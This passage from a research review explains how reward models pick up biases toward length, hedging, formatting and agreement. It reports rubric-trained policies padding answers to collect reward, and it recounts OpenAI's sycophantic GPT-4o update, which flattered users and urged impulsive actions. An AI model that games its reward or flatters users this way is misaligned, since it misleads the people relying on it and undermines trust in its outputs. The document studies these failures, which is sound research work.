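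The penalty for hedging persisted even where a reward model was unreliable. On mathematics questions that the larger Skywork Qwen model got wrong, it scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time.

Sycophancy is harder to test because agreeing with a user is often reasonable. Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which the reward model ranked the correct answer first without a hint. They then added a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models switched to the user's answer on 24% to 63% of questions. Rates varied by subject as well as by model. The Skywork Llama model switched on 51% of mathematics questions but only 12% of PlausibleQA questions.

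The figure for the DeBERTa model probably overstates how much it favors the user's answer. When the user suggested the *correct* answer to questions the model had already got right, it chose that answer only 60% of the time, so the added line seems to have disrupted its scores whichever answer the user named. The Ai2 model more clearly favors the user's answer, which it chose 99.6% of the time when the user was right and 58% of the time when the user was wrong.

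The order of the options in multiple-choice questions also affected accuracy. Fein and colleagues moved the correct choice through positions A to D. The standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from 0.8 points for the Skywork Llama model on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, to 27.7 points for the DeBERTa model on mathematics.

When the question listed the options in an ordinary sentence, the DeBERTa model did better when the correct option came last, while the newer models generally did better when it came first. Developers rarely train reward models on multiple-choice questions, so this position bias matters less for everyday chat than length or agreement. The bias could still affect a policy when a user asks it to choose from a list.

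Fein and colleagues reduced many of the length, hedging and position effects with a simple edit to each network's internal representation. They couldn't reduce wrongful agreement this way without side effects, such as reducing helpful agreement too.

### Familiar styles and inherited values

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models prefer text that resembles the output of a particular language model, a preference that annotators would be unlikely to name. For each of 4,800 answers, they calculated how probable the text was under one language model and subtracted the median for nine others. A high result means that the text is unusually typical of that model. They correlated these results with the reward models' scores.

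The correlations were weak on average (0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value), but some were considerably larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The three Skywork models gave lower scores to text typical of the older Llama 2 chat models, while the DeBERTa model gave it higher scores.

The Qwen result also appears in reward models built on Llama and DeBERTa, so a reward model's preference for its own family can't explain it. The preference data may contain many preferred answers that resemble Qwen's. Qwen2.5 may also assign more probability to good answers than the other language models do, in which case part of the correlation reflects quality. Subtracting the median removes what makes a text probable under most models, but it doesn't remove this difference between Qwen2.5 and the others.

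Other preferences come from the original language model, as with the reward models that gave their top scores to "Love" and "Freedom". Christian and colleagues found a similar split among ten leading reward models built on Gemma and Llama. Using 54 versions of the question, they had the models score words that psychologists had sorted into agency (such as success and ability) and communion (such as friendship and family). Across the models' whole shared vocabulary, the ten top-scoring words for the Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

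When the question was about the worst thing ever, the difference reversed, and the Llama-based models ranked communion words higher than the Gemma-based models did. A reward model that only favoured familiar words would have ranked the same words highly for both questions.

The original language models had the same split in their word probabilities before any preference training. Christian and colleagues compared the models using DPO's rearranged formula, which treats $\beta \log(\pi_2/\pi_1)$ as the reward that would turn language model $\pi_1$ into $\pi_2$. This ratio can become very large for words that neither model would ever use, so they weighted each logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. On this measure, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons with a Gemma 2 model as $\pi_1$ and a Llama 3 model as $\pi_2$. The gap generally grew with model size.

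Training on a large preference dataset may not remove the difference between Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models. Christian and colleagues still found a marked difference between models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 preferences. That team's training method deliberately preserves some of the original language model's abilities, and it may have preserved the model's leanings too. A preference for freedom over love isn't clearly spurious, since nobody has established which answer is better. But correcting mistakes in the labels wouldn't necessarily remove the preference, because the labels didn't create it.

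### Rubrics and language-model judges

Many developers now replace or supplement the single learned score with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A language model acting as a judge, or verifier, checks which criteria an answer meets. If criterion $k$ has a positive weight $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

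This formula has no term for length, but Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that answers became 1.6 to 4.1 times as long when they trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions. Answers grew most with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, but they also grew with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. In the medical run with the stronger verifier, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

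The contents of the rubrics suggest why. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or a safety disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on the absence of faults such as false or invented statements, so adding a sentence can earn credit with little risk. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't rebalance the rubrics and train again, so they describe the link as a correlation.

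Three leading language models also judged answers from before and after the medical run with the stronger verifier. They favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but favoured the original model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model's answers 1.1 points higher for completeness but 0.9 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

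The instructions for the comparison without a rubric may have widened the gap. Judges had to pay special attention to false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalises the kind of answer the rubric encouraged.

The verifier's own mistakes add to the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the medical verifier, the three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria, by weight, that it had newly accepted since the previous check early in training, and 65% by the end. In many of these mistakes, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion or was merely on the right topic. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the medical figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

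Language-model judges without rubrics can also reward formatting directly. In paired tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo favoured the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with links 87.25%, the one with emojis 86.75% and the one with lists 75.75%. In the preference datasets they examined, people also tended to choose answers with bold text and lists, though usually less strongly than GPT-4 did, and they showed no similar preference for emojis and links. Replacing human annotators with a judge can therefore add preferences that the humans didn't have. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on improving automatically written rubrics, cites evidence that policies learn to exploit hidden biases in the judge.

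### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the sycophantic GPT-4o update that the company released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. Besides flattering users, the update validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had judged the behaviour unacceptable and changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

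OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights affect how the models behave. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how memory was used, and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

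This explanation fits the evidence from reward models, but it doesn't come from a controlled test. OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights of the signals or compare the update with a version trained without the thumbs data, so it is uncertain how much each change contributed.

The update also passed most of OpenAI's checks. It did well on the standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new model. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval by agreeing would tend to do well in them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive user results, and later called that the wrong decision.

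## How does a slight skew in the data become a strong preference?

Annotators' shared habits can skew preference data only slightly. In three open datasets from the early years of RLHF, the longer answer won 56% to 63% of comparisons. Reward models trained on them still gave scores that closely tracked length, and policies trained on those scores wrote answers up to 2.3 times as long as before.

### From a 56% skew to a 0.72 correlation

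Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) trained reward models on WebGPT (people's comparisons of answers to open-ended questions), Stack (technical forum answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (pairs that a language model wrote under helpful and unhelpful instructions). To measure how strongly the models preferred longer answers, they sampled eight answers to each prompt and correlated score with length within each set. They also retrained the models after dropping pairs until, for each size of length difference, the longer answer won half the time.

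| Dataset | Longer answer wins | Reward model's accuracy | Score–length correlation | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

As calculated earlier, a 60% win rate for longer answers justifies a lead of only about 0.41 points. Even this weak preference can produce a very high correlation between score and length, because correlation measures how closely the two vary together, not how many points a longer answer gains. If only length affected the scores, the correlation could be 1 however small the gain.

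A strong correlation between reward and length can therefore mean that the model has learned little besides a preference for longer answers. WebGPT has the smallest skew of the three datasets but the highest correlation, and its reward model was only six points more accurate than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

### Length as a stand-in for quality

Suppose one answer in each pair is more useful and wins 80% of the time, whatever its length. Suppose also that the longer answer is more useful in two thirds of pairs. The longer answer then wins $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.2 = 60\%$ of comparisons, even though the raters don't care about length.

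What a reward model learns from these labels depends on how well it can recognise usefulness. If it always can, the best-fitting scores put the more useful answer ahead by 1.39 and add nothing for length. If it can't at all, they add the full 0.41 for length. If it recognises the more useful answer in three pairs out of four, they still add 0.34 for length, because length helps to predict the label when the model misjudges usefulness. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

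Length is also easy to learn. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. Most gaps stayed near zero. The pairs that the model ranked confidently and correctly were mostly ones in which the longer answer had won, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs in which the shorter answer had won. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small set of easy, length-biased examples dominates training.

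*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a simplified classifier will learn a spurious feature before the genuine one if the spurious feature is common and strong enough. In the Bradley-Terry loss, pairs that the model already ranks correctly change it less. Once a model has learned to use length, it therefore learns less about quality from pairs where length predicts the preferred response.

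In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) relate a model's reliance on a spurious feature to how simple that feature is and how strongly it correlates with the genuine one. They also prove that this reliance can improve predictions on new data from the same source. A reward model may therefore be more accurate on held-out pairs because it uses response length.

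### Mean spurious bias and core-spurious correlation

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how preference training picks up spurious features. Moya and colleagues analyse DPO with a reward that is a weighted sum of "core" features, which determine quality, and spurious features. They assume that score differences are small, so they can approximate the logistic function with a straight line.

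The result is simplest with one feature of each kind. Let $\Delta q$ be the chosen answer's quality minus the rejected answer's, and let $\Delta s$ be the same difference in length, with both scaled so that their average square is 1. Two properties of the data then matter:

- **Mean spurious bias** is $m_s = \mathbb{E}[\Delta s]$, the average amount by which chosen answers are longer than rejected ones.
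- **Core-spurious correlation** is $\rho = \mathbb{E}[\Delta q\,\Delta s]$, which is positive when the better answer in a pair tends to be the longer one, whichever of them won.

Writing $m_q$ for the average of $\Delta q$, the reward that training attaches to each unit of length is

$$w_s = \frac{2\,(m_s - \rho\, m_q)}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The term $m_s$ is the skew in the data, and $\rho\,m_q$ is the part of the skew that quality accounts for. In the example above, coding each difference as +1 or −1 gives $m_s = 0.2$, $m_q = 0.6$ and $\rho = 1/3$. The two terms cancel, so length earns no reward, as it should. If the model correctly identifies the more useful response in only three pairs out of four, its quality signal has $m_q = 0.3$ and $\rho = 1/6$. Quality then accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.2 skew, and $w_s$ is 0.31, close to the exact answer of 0.34.

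Moya and colleagues prove that if either $m_s$ or $\rho$ is nonzero, the spurious weight is almost always nonzero, since it vanishes only when the two terms cancel exactly. But exact cancellation is less of a coincidence than this suggests, because the terms always cancel for small score gaps if labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with a weight $w$ on quality and none on length. In that case, $m_q = w/2$ and $m_s = \rho w/2$.

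*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers' summary for a general audience, says that a model will put weight on how good an answer looks even if the labels perfectly match its actual quality. This can happen, but only with a further cause. For example, annotators may favour length for its own sake, the network may fail to detect part of what makes an answer good, or length may rise with quality only up to a point.

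A model can learn to rely on irrelevant features even when the labels are correct. In one experiment, Moya and colleagues trained a small Llama model to choose between hotels, with labels that depended only on relevant attributes such as price, distance and star rating. In the training data, irrelevant details such as lobby size and number of employees almost perfectly tracked quality. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar data, 74% when the irrelevant details no longer tracked quality, and 64% when the relationship was reversed. The experiment doesn't show how large this effect usually is, because the correlation was far stronger than the one between length and quality in ordinary preference data.

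In a test with a small neural network and artificial data, accuracy under reversed correlations stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. More data from the same source reduces random error in the weights but leaves $m_s$ and $\rho$ unchanged, a point the same team repeats in *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026). The team proposes adding pairs of equally good answers with random labels.

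The formula also shows why balancing a dataset by length can overcorrect. If longer answers win half the time but are still usually better, $m_s$ is zero, $\rho\,m_q$ is positive, and the model learns to penalise length. In the running example, dropping pairs at random until the split is even subtracts 0.41 from the reward for length. That reward would fall from 0 to −0.41 for a model that recognised usefulness perfectly, and from 0.34 to −0.07 for the one that was right three times in four. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which cancels the average difference in style between chosen and rejected answers, acknowledges that this doesn't remove the effect of correlation.

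After balancing, the correlations for WebGPT and Stack were slightly negative, which fits this account. But accuracy on WebGPT also fell to 52.6%, so that model had learned almost nothing about quality. RLCD fits less well, because its correlation remained at 0.62 even with no skew left in the data. The reward model may have learned signs of helpfulness that are more common in longer answers, or it may have started with a preference for length.

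### The Skywork puzzle

The public Skywork preference dataset is a harder case because its skew appears to run the other way. By one count, its chosen answers average 623 tokens and its rejected answers 707. Yet a standard reward model trained on it produces scores that correlate with length at 0.53 on RM-Bench, the benchmark that varies style and correctness separately. If better answers are also longer, both terms in the formula should push this model towards penalising length.

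Chosen answers can be shorter on average even when they are longer in most pairs. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer in nine pairs and 1,290 tokens shorter in the tenth, chosen answers are 84 tokens shorter on average, the same difference as in Skywork. The preferred length may also vary with the prompt. A short refusal should beat a long harmful answer, while a detailed explanation may beat a brief one. A network that reads the prompt can learn both patterns, and a test with few refusals would mainly show the preference for detail.

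Annotators could favour length even if the longer answer loses most comparisons. Suppose the longer answer is the more useful one in only a third of pairs, and the more useful answer wins 80% of the time overall. If length had no effect, the longer answer would win 40% of comparisons. If it wins 45% instead, annotators must be favouring length, and the formula gives a positive length weight of about 0.23.

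The test set could also create a correlation if its better answers are longer. This explanation is weak for RM-Bench, where every correct and every wrong answer appears in the same three styles. Pooling different prompts is a more serious concern, because the length correlations Fein and colleagues measured on AlpacaEval were much weaker among answers to the same prompt.

But pooling can't be the whole explanation. The reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on Skywork data did far better on RM-Bench's Easy split than on its Hard split, and both splits compare answers to the same prompt. The model clearly relied on style, but not necessarily on length. RM-Bench's most heavily formatted answers are also among its longest, so a preference for formatting can look like a preference for length. Suppose the three versions of an answer have 40, 400 and 420 tokens, and only the last uses Markdown.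 If a reward model gave one point for Markdown and ignored everything else, its scores would have a correlation of 0.54 with length.

Formatting is therefore a strong candidate, especially since Wang and colleagues say that surface cues predict the chosen answer in the Skywork data. Comparing only the concise and detailed plain-text versions would test this, because neither contains Markdown. If the model still scored the longer version higher, formatting couldn't be the reason.

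The original language model may also contribute. Wang and colleagues started from Gemma 2 9B Instruct, which was already tuned to answer users' questions and may already have favored long, formatted answers. Christian and colleagues showed that inherited preferences can survive training on tens of thousands of pairs, but they studied preferences between words. Training several different starting models on the same Skywork pairs would show how much of the length preference is inherited.

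### From reward model to policy

Even a small bias in the reward can change a policy a lot. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two equally good answers, and the reward model gives one of them an unearned 0.1 points. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{0.1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.05$ this is $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so the policy writes the favoured answer 88% of the time. At $\beta = 0.04$, the penalty coefficient that Singhal and colleagues used, the factor is about 12.

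If the longer of two equally good answers wins 60% of comparisons, the fitted reward model scores it higher by $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. The optimal policy then multiplies the longer answer's odds by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ it would reproduce the annotators' 60–40 split. At $\beta = 0.05$ the factor is $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300. The reward model in this example fits the annotators' habit accurately, so the amplification comes entirely from optimisation. Real training moves towards this optimum but stops well short of it.

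Genuine differences in quality grow in the same way, so a bias matters most when answers are nearly equal in quality. Accuracy tests often miss such a bias. If one answer in a test pair deserves to score 1 point higher, adding an unearned 0.1 to the other's score doesn't change the ranking. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that two reward models can rank every pair identically and still produce different policies, because the policy depends on the size of the score differences. For example, doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

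Optimisation also favours answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose that quality varies between answers with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, both normally distributed. This reward model ranks 85% of random pairs correctly. The best-scoring of 16 answers beats the average answer by 1.97 points on the reward model's scale, but its true quality is only 1.58 higher, so the score overstates the improvement by 0.39. With 1,000 answers, the score overstates it by 0.72. The reward model is equally accurate in both cases, but a wider search finds answers with larger errors in their favour.

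In this example quality keeps rising, only more slowly than the score. Quality can fall when the error grows without limit and the benefit doesn't. The first few hundred words of an answer may be useful and the next thousand padding, but a reward model that adds 0.1 points per hundred words will keep raising the score. Ordinary test pairs contain few answers that extreme, because nothing pushed the models that wrote them to produce any. Lamparth and colleagues call this a gap between measurement and optimisation. Developers check the reward model on one set of answers, and training then moves the policy towards another.

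Singhal and colleagues measured how much of a policy's improvement came from longer answers. They grouped answers into 20-token bands and compared scores before and after training within each band, so that any gain they found couldn't come from a shift to longer bands.

| Dataset | Average length before training | After training | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2% |
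| Stack | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 27% |

WebGPT's labels favored the longer answer only 56% of the time, but almost all of the trained policy's gain in score came from writing longer answers. About 2% of the gain came from other changes, though this figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. Tripling the KL penalty kept the average length to 120 tokens and raised that share to 15%. On Stack, answers were already near the length limit, so the policy had less to gain from writing more.

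Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Training with the learned reward had given win rates of 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges may favour length themselves, but that doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy lengthened its answers by adding description.

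## Can preference data alone separate quality from artefact?

The judges that preferred the length-only policy's answers may have been responding to their length or to the added description. More comparisons of the same kind would show how often longer answers win, but not which of these explains the preference.

### Many rewards fit the same choices

The Bradley-Terry model predicts choices using only the difference between two answers' scores, so a developer could add 5 points to every answer to a cooking prompt and subtract 3 from every answer to a legal prompt without changing any predicted choice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that preference data can therefore determine score differences between answers to the same prompt, but not the scores themselves.

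This ambiguity doesn't affect the optimal policy, because a constant added to the reward of every answer to a prompt also appears in $Z(x)$ and cancels. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes more generally that developers often don't need a unique reward, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome.

Other ambiguities do change the policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies cases where several reward functions fit equally well even with infinite data. Suppose that in every pair, as in the rice example, the more useful answer is also the longer one, and that it wins 80% of the time. The best-fitting scores put it ahead by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. A reward model can give all 1.39 points for usefulness, all of them for length,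 or half for each, and all three versions have the same loss however many such pairs are collected. They disagree when a short, useful answer is compared with a long, padded one. The first puts the useful answer 1.39 ahead, the second puts the padded answer 1.39 ahead, and the third scores them equally.

Real datasets contain some short, useful answers, so the overlap is rarely perfect. But if those exceptions are scarce, nearly all the evidence about which feature matters comes from a few examples. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on UltraFeedback, whose answers are rated for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated labels from a known reward, weighted one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on instruction-following, and varied how strongly the two ratings correlated in the training data.

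| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the correlation is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar pairs barely changed, so an ordinary test would have missed most of the problem. The correlation between the two ratings is 0.63 across all of UltraFeedback. The reward model couldn't weigh the two features correctly even though both were genuine here.

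*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes an extreme case in which a learned reward predicts held-out preferences almost perfectly by using irrelevant features, but produces bad behaviour when a policy optimises it.

If a developer collected many comparisons covering every combination of usefulness and length, the data would fully determine the score differences. But those differences would reflect what annotators choose, including any shared habit of favouring length. If the fitted reward is $r = q + b$, where $q$ is quality and $b$ is the effect of that habit, the labels determine only the sum $r$, and any split between $q$ and $b$ fits them equally well.

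When the comparisons are consistent with more than one reward function, the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. The Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models that Christian and colleagues trained on identical data are one example. *RewardBench 2* (2025) provides another by showing that reward models rank answers written by their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models do. The effect remained when the researchers separated the models by training data.

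### Length can be evidence of quality

Longer answers often contain more information, so removing the influence of length altogether could also remove a signal of quality. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) divide an answer's appeal into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They estimate it with conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the prompt is known.

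They tested the division by having GPT-4 rewrite its own answers and then judge the rewrites against the originals. Pasting the same answer three times tripled the length but added no information, and the result won less than half the time. Asking for more detail raised both the information mass and the win rate, while asking for concision lowered both. Human judges agreed on the order, preferring the detailed answers to the originals 61.6% of the time and the concise ones only 10.8% of the time.

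When Hu and colleagues compared the detailed answers with others of similar length, the human win rate fell to 56.0%, losing about half of its lead over an even split. The new comparison answers were also different texts, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of length.

Information mass is only a rough stand-in for useful content, because irrelevant facts also make an answer less predictable. In the same experiments, answers full of broad, unrelated detail lost to the originals despite having similar entropy. Hu and colleagues count this irrelevance as low desirability, so desirability has to cover relevance too. They also assume that desirability and information mass add up.

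A bias is hard to diagnose from scores alone. Hu and colleagues found that ten reward models generally scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest, and took this as evidence of length bias. But the human judges had ranked the answers in the same order, so the reward models may have valued the information, the length, or both.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right length depends on the request. "Explain to me like I'm five" calls for a fuller answer than a question about what makes garlic spicy. They trained reward models on WebGPT and applied two existing remedies for length bias, one that balanced the data by length and one that gave the network separate outputs for length and quality. On the pairs they classed as length-sensitive, the failure rate rose from 19% to 44% and 45%. Overall accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1%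 and 57.9%.

The first result is weaker than it looks because Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, so the labels helped to define the groups. If the length-sensitive pairs are mainly those in which the longer answer won, reducing a preference for length will cause more failures there even if length adds nothing to quality. Failures on the other pairs fell from 64% to 37% and 39%. The loss of overall accuracy doesn't depend on the sorting, but it could still mean that the models had stopped reproducing a habit of the annotators.

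Bu and colleagues also trained policies and had GPT-4o compare them on length-sensitive prompts. It preferred the policy from the uncorrected reward model 56% of the time and the one from the balanced data 20% of the time, with ties in the rest. The balanced policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 261 for the uncorrected policy and 198 before reinforcement learning. The balanced policy had probably become too brief for some requests, although any bias towards length in GPT-4o's judgements would exaggerate the loss in quality. Bu and colleagues' own method adjusts the weight given to length for each prompt.

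Lamparth and colleagues describe length as reflecting several influences at once. Length can directly improve an answer by making it more complete, but it also varies with hedging, sycophancy and the padding that models add when they are unsure. Calling length as a whole "spurious" or "relevant" therefore ignores some of these influences. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features that the label partly depends on. It argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks and that models should not be trained to ignore it completely.

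### Marginal and conditional independence

A small example shows the drawback of that goal. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, one answer is better and one is longer. The longer answer is also the better one in 70 pairs, and it comes first in 50 of the 100. Let $Q$ be the position of the better answer, $L$ the position of the longer one, and $V$ the judge's verdict.

A perfect judge always picks the better answer, so $V = Q$. This judge picks the longer answer in 70 pairs, so the verdict shares $1 - H(0.7) \approx 0.119$ bits with length. The judge ignores length, but the verdict still carries this information because quality and length are correlated.

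**Marginal independence** requires the verdict to be independent of length, so that $I(V;L) = 0$. The judge must then pick the longer answer in exactly 50 of the 100 pairs, although the longer answer is better in 70. At least 20 verdicts must be wrong, which caps accuracy at 80%. To reach that cap, the judge must be right on all 30 pairs in which the shorter answer is better. It must also reject the better answer in 20 of the other 70 pairs, so a rule meant to remove a bias ends up penalising length.

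The same limit appears in research on fairness, where marginal independence is called demographic parity and $L$ is a person's group. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that if the true answer is "yes" more often in one group than in another, a predictor that outputs "yes" equally often in both must have group error rates that add up to at least the difference between the true rates. In the example, the first answer is better 70% of the time when it is longer and 30% of the time when it is shorter. The difference is 40 points, so the two error rates must average at least 20%. If quality and length were unrelated, the difference and the lower bound on error would both be zero.

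**Conditional independence** requires only that length $L$ adds no information about the verdict $V$ once the true quality $Q$ is known, or $I(V;L \mid Q) = 0$. A perfect judge meets this condition because $Q$ already determines the verdict. An imperfect judge meets it if it is equally accurate whether the better answer is long or short. Fairness researchers call this requirement equalised odds.

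| Judge | Right when the longer answer is better | Right when the shorter answer is better | Accuracy | $I(V;L)$ | $I(V;L \mid Q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 100% | 0.119 | 0 |
| Best with marginal independence | 50 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 80% | 0 | 0.118 |
| Errors unrelated to length | 63 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 90% | 0.075 | 0 |
| Favours length | 68 of 70 | 22 of 30 | 90% | 0.205 | 0.087 |

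The last two judges are equally accurate, but only one favours length, and the conditional measure can tell them apart. The marginal measure can't do this alone, because it gives the perfect judge a worse result than the judge that wrongly rejects 20 long answers.

Nobody has recorded $Q$. A developer could use the preference label instead, but this can hide bias. Suppose the labels came from the judge in the last row. A reward model that copied every label would show zero conditional dependence given the label, because the label would fully determine its verdict. Given true quality, the model would still have the judge's 0.087 bits of bias.

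### What extra knowledge could settle it?

Even the conditional measure describes only the answers in the dataset, not what would happen if someone changed them. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy set of restaurant reviews to show that a feature can predict a label without affecting it, and that the reverse is also possible. If reviewers tend to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" wouldn't make the review negative. Changing "is" to "isn't" does reverse the meaning, but if negation is equally common in positive and negative reviews, the word "isn't" alone carries no information about the sentiment.

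Controlled rewrites supply the missing evidence by changing one property and holding the rest fixed. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two tests that use them. An invariance test changes something that should not matter and checks that the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse the true label and checks that the prediction also reverses. Developers can also train on such rewrites. In either case, an analyst must first decide what should not matter.

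A rewrite can't always change one feature of an answer while keeping another fixed. Lamparth and colleagues give the example of length and the number of exclamation marks, since a very short answer has little room for them. Length and information are similarly linked, because an editor can pad an answer without adding information but can't add much information without making the answer longer.

A more direct method is to use trusted labels. If experts could establish true quality for a sample of pairs, a developer could fill in the last column of the table for any reward model. This is practical for mathematics problems with known answers, but much harder where experts disagree about the goal. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same responses with the same rubric. Their reliability was only 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 means perfect agreement. Interviews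 showed that the differences came from incompatible clinical frameworks, not careless rating.

Causal assumptions can also narrow the possible explanations of preference data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume, among other things, that nothing hidden influences both which answers people see and which they prefer. This assumption easily fails when users write their own prompts. Doctors, for example, ask more specialised questions, receive more technical answers and may like technical detail more than other people do. A reward model could then learn that technical answers are better for everyone.

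Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated a similar problem with HH-RLHF. Some labellers judged helpfulness and saw only requests for help, while others judged harmlessness and saw only prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. Three kinds of reward model learned these combinations well. When the prompts were swapped, so that the models had to predict what helpfulness labellers would choose on the provocative prompts and vice versa, all three scored just below 55%. Mixing the prompts during training improved the results. They conclude that developers should deliberately vary the features and prompts they collect rather than rely on what ordinary use produces.

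Finally, a developer can state what counts as quality. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each annotator could be consistent, so asking the same people again wouldn't reveal that they understand the word differently. Clearer instructions might help, but someone has to choose which meaning they should express.

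### Is "spurious" a value judgement?

In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) argue that this kind of choice is always present. Of the 287 papers they examined, only 12 used a causal definition of a spurious correlation. The others objected to a correlation because it didn't hold in new data (44% of all papers), was irrelevant to the task (36%), could cause harm (28%) or was something a human wouldn't use (18%). Some papers gave more than one reason. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what a developer or user wants from the model, and is rarely a property of the data alone.

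Whether a reward model's preference for longer answers is spurious depends on the standard used. If annotators everywhere favour longer answers, a model that does the same will generalise well to new annotators and behave much as humans do, so by those two standards its preference isn't spurious. Someone who thinks only content is relevant will still call it spurious, and so may someone worried about wasting readers' time.

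Even given this argument, some preferences are clearly errors. In the RM-Bench example about Schrödinger's cat, adding a closing remark made the reward model prefer the wrong explanation to the correct one, though the remark didn't fix the error. Someone who asks for an explanation of a physics experiment wants a correct one, so the model failed by any of Bell and Wang's standards. Preferring an answer because it is pasted three times is also clearly an error.

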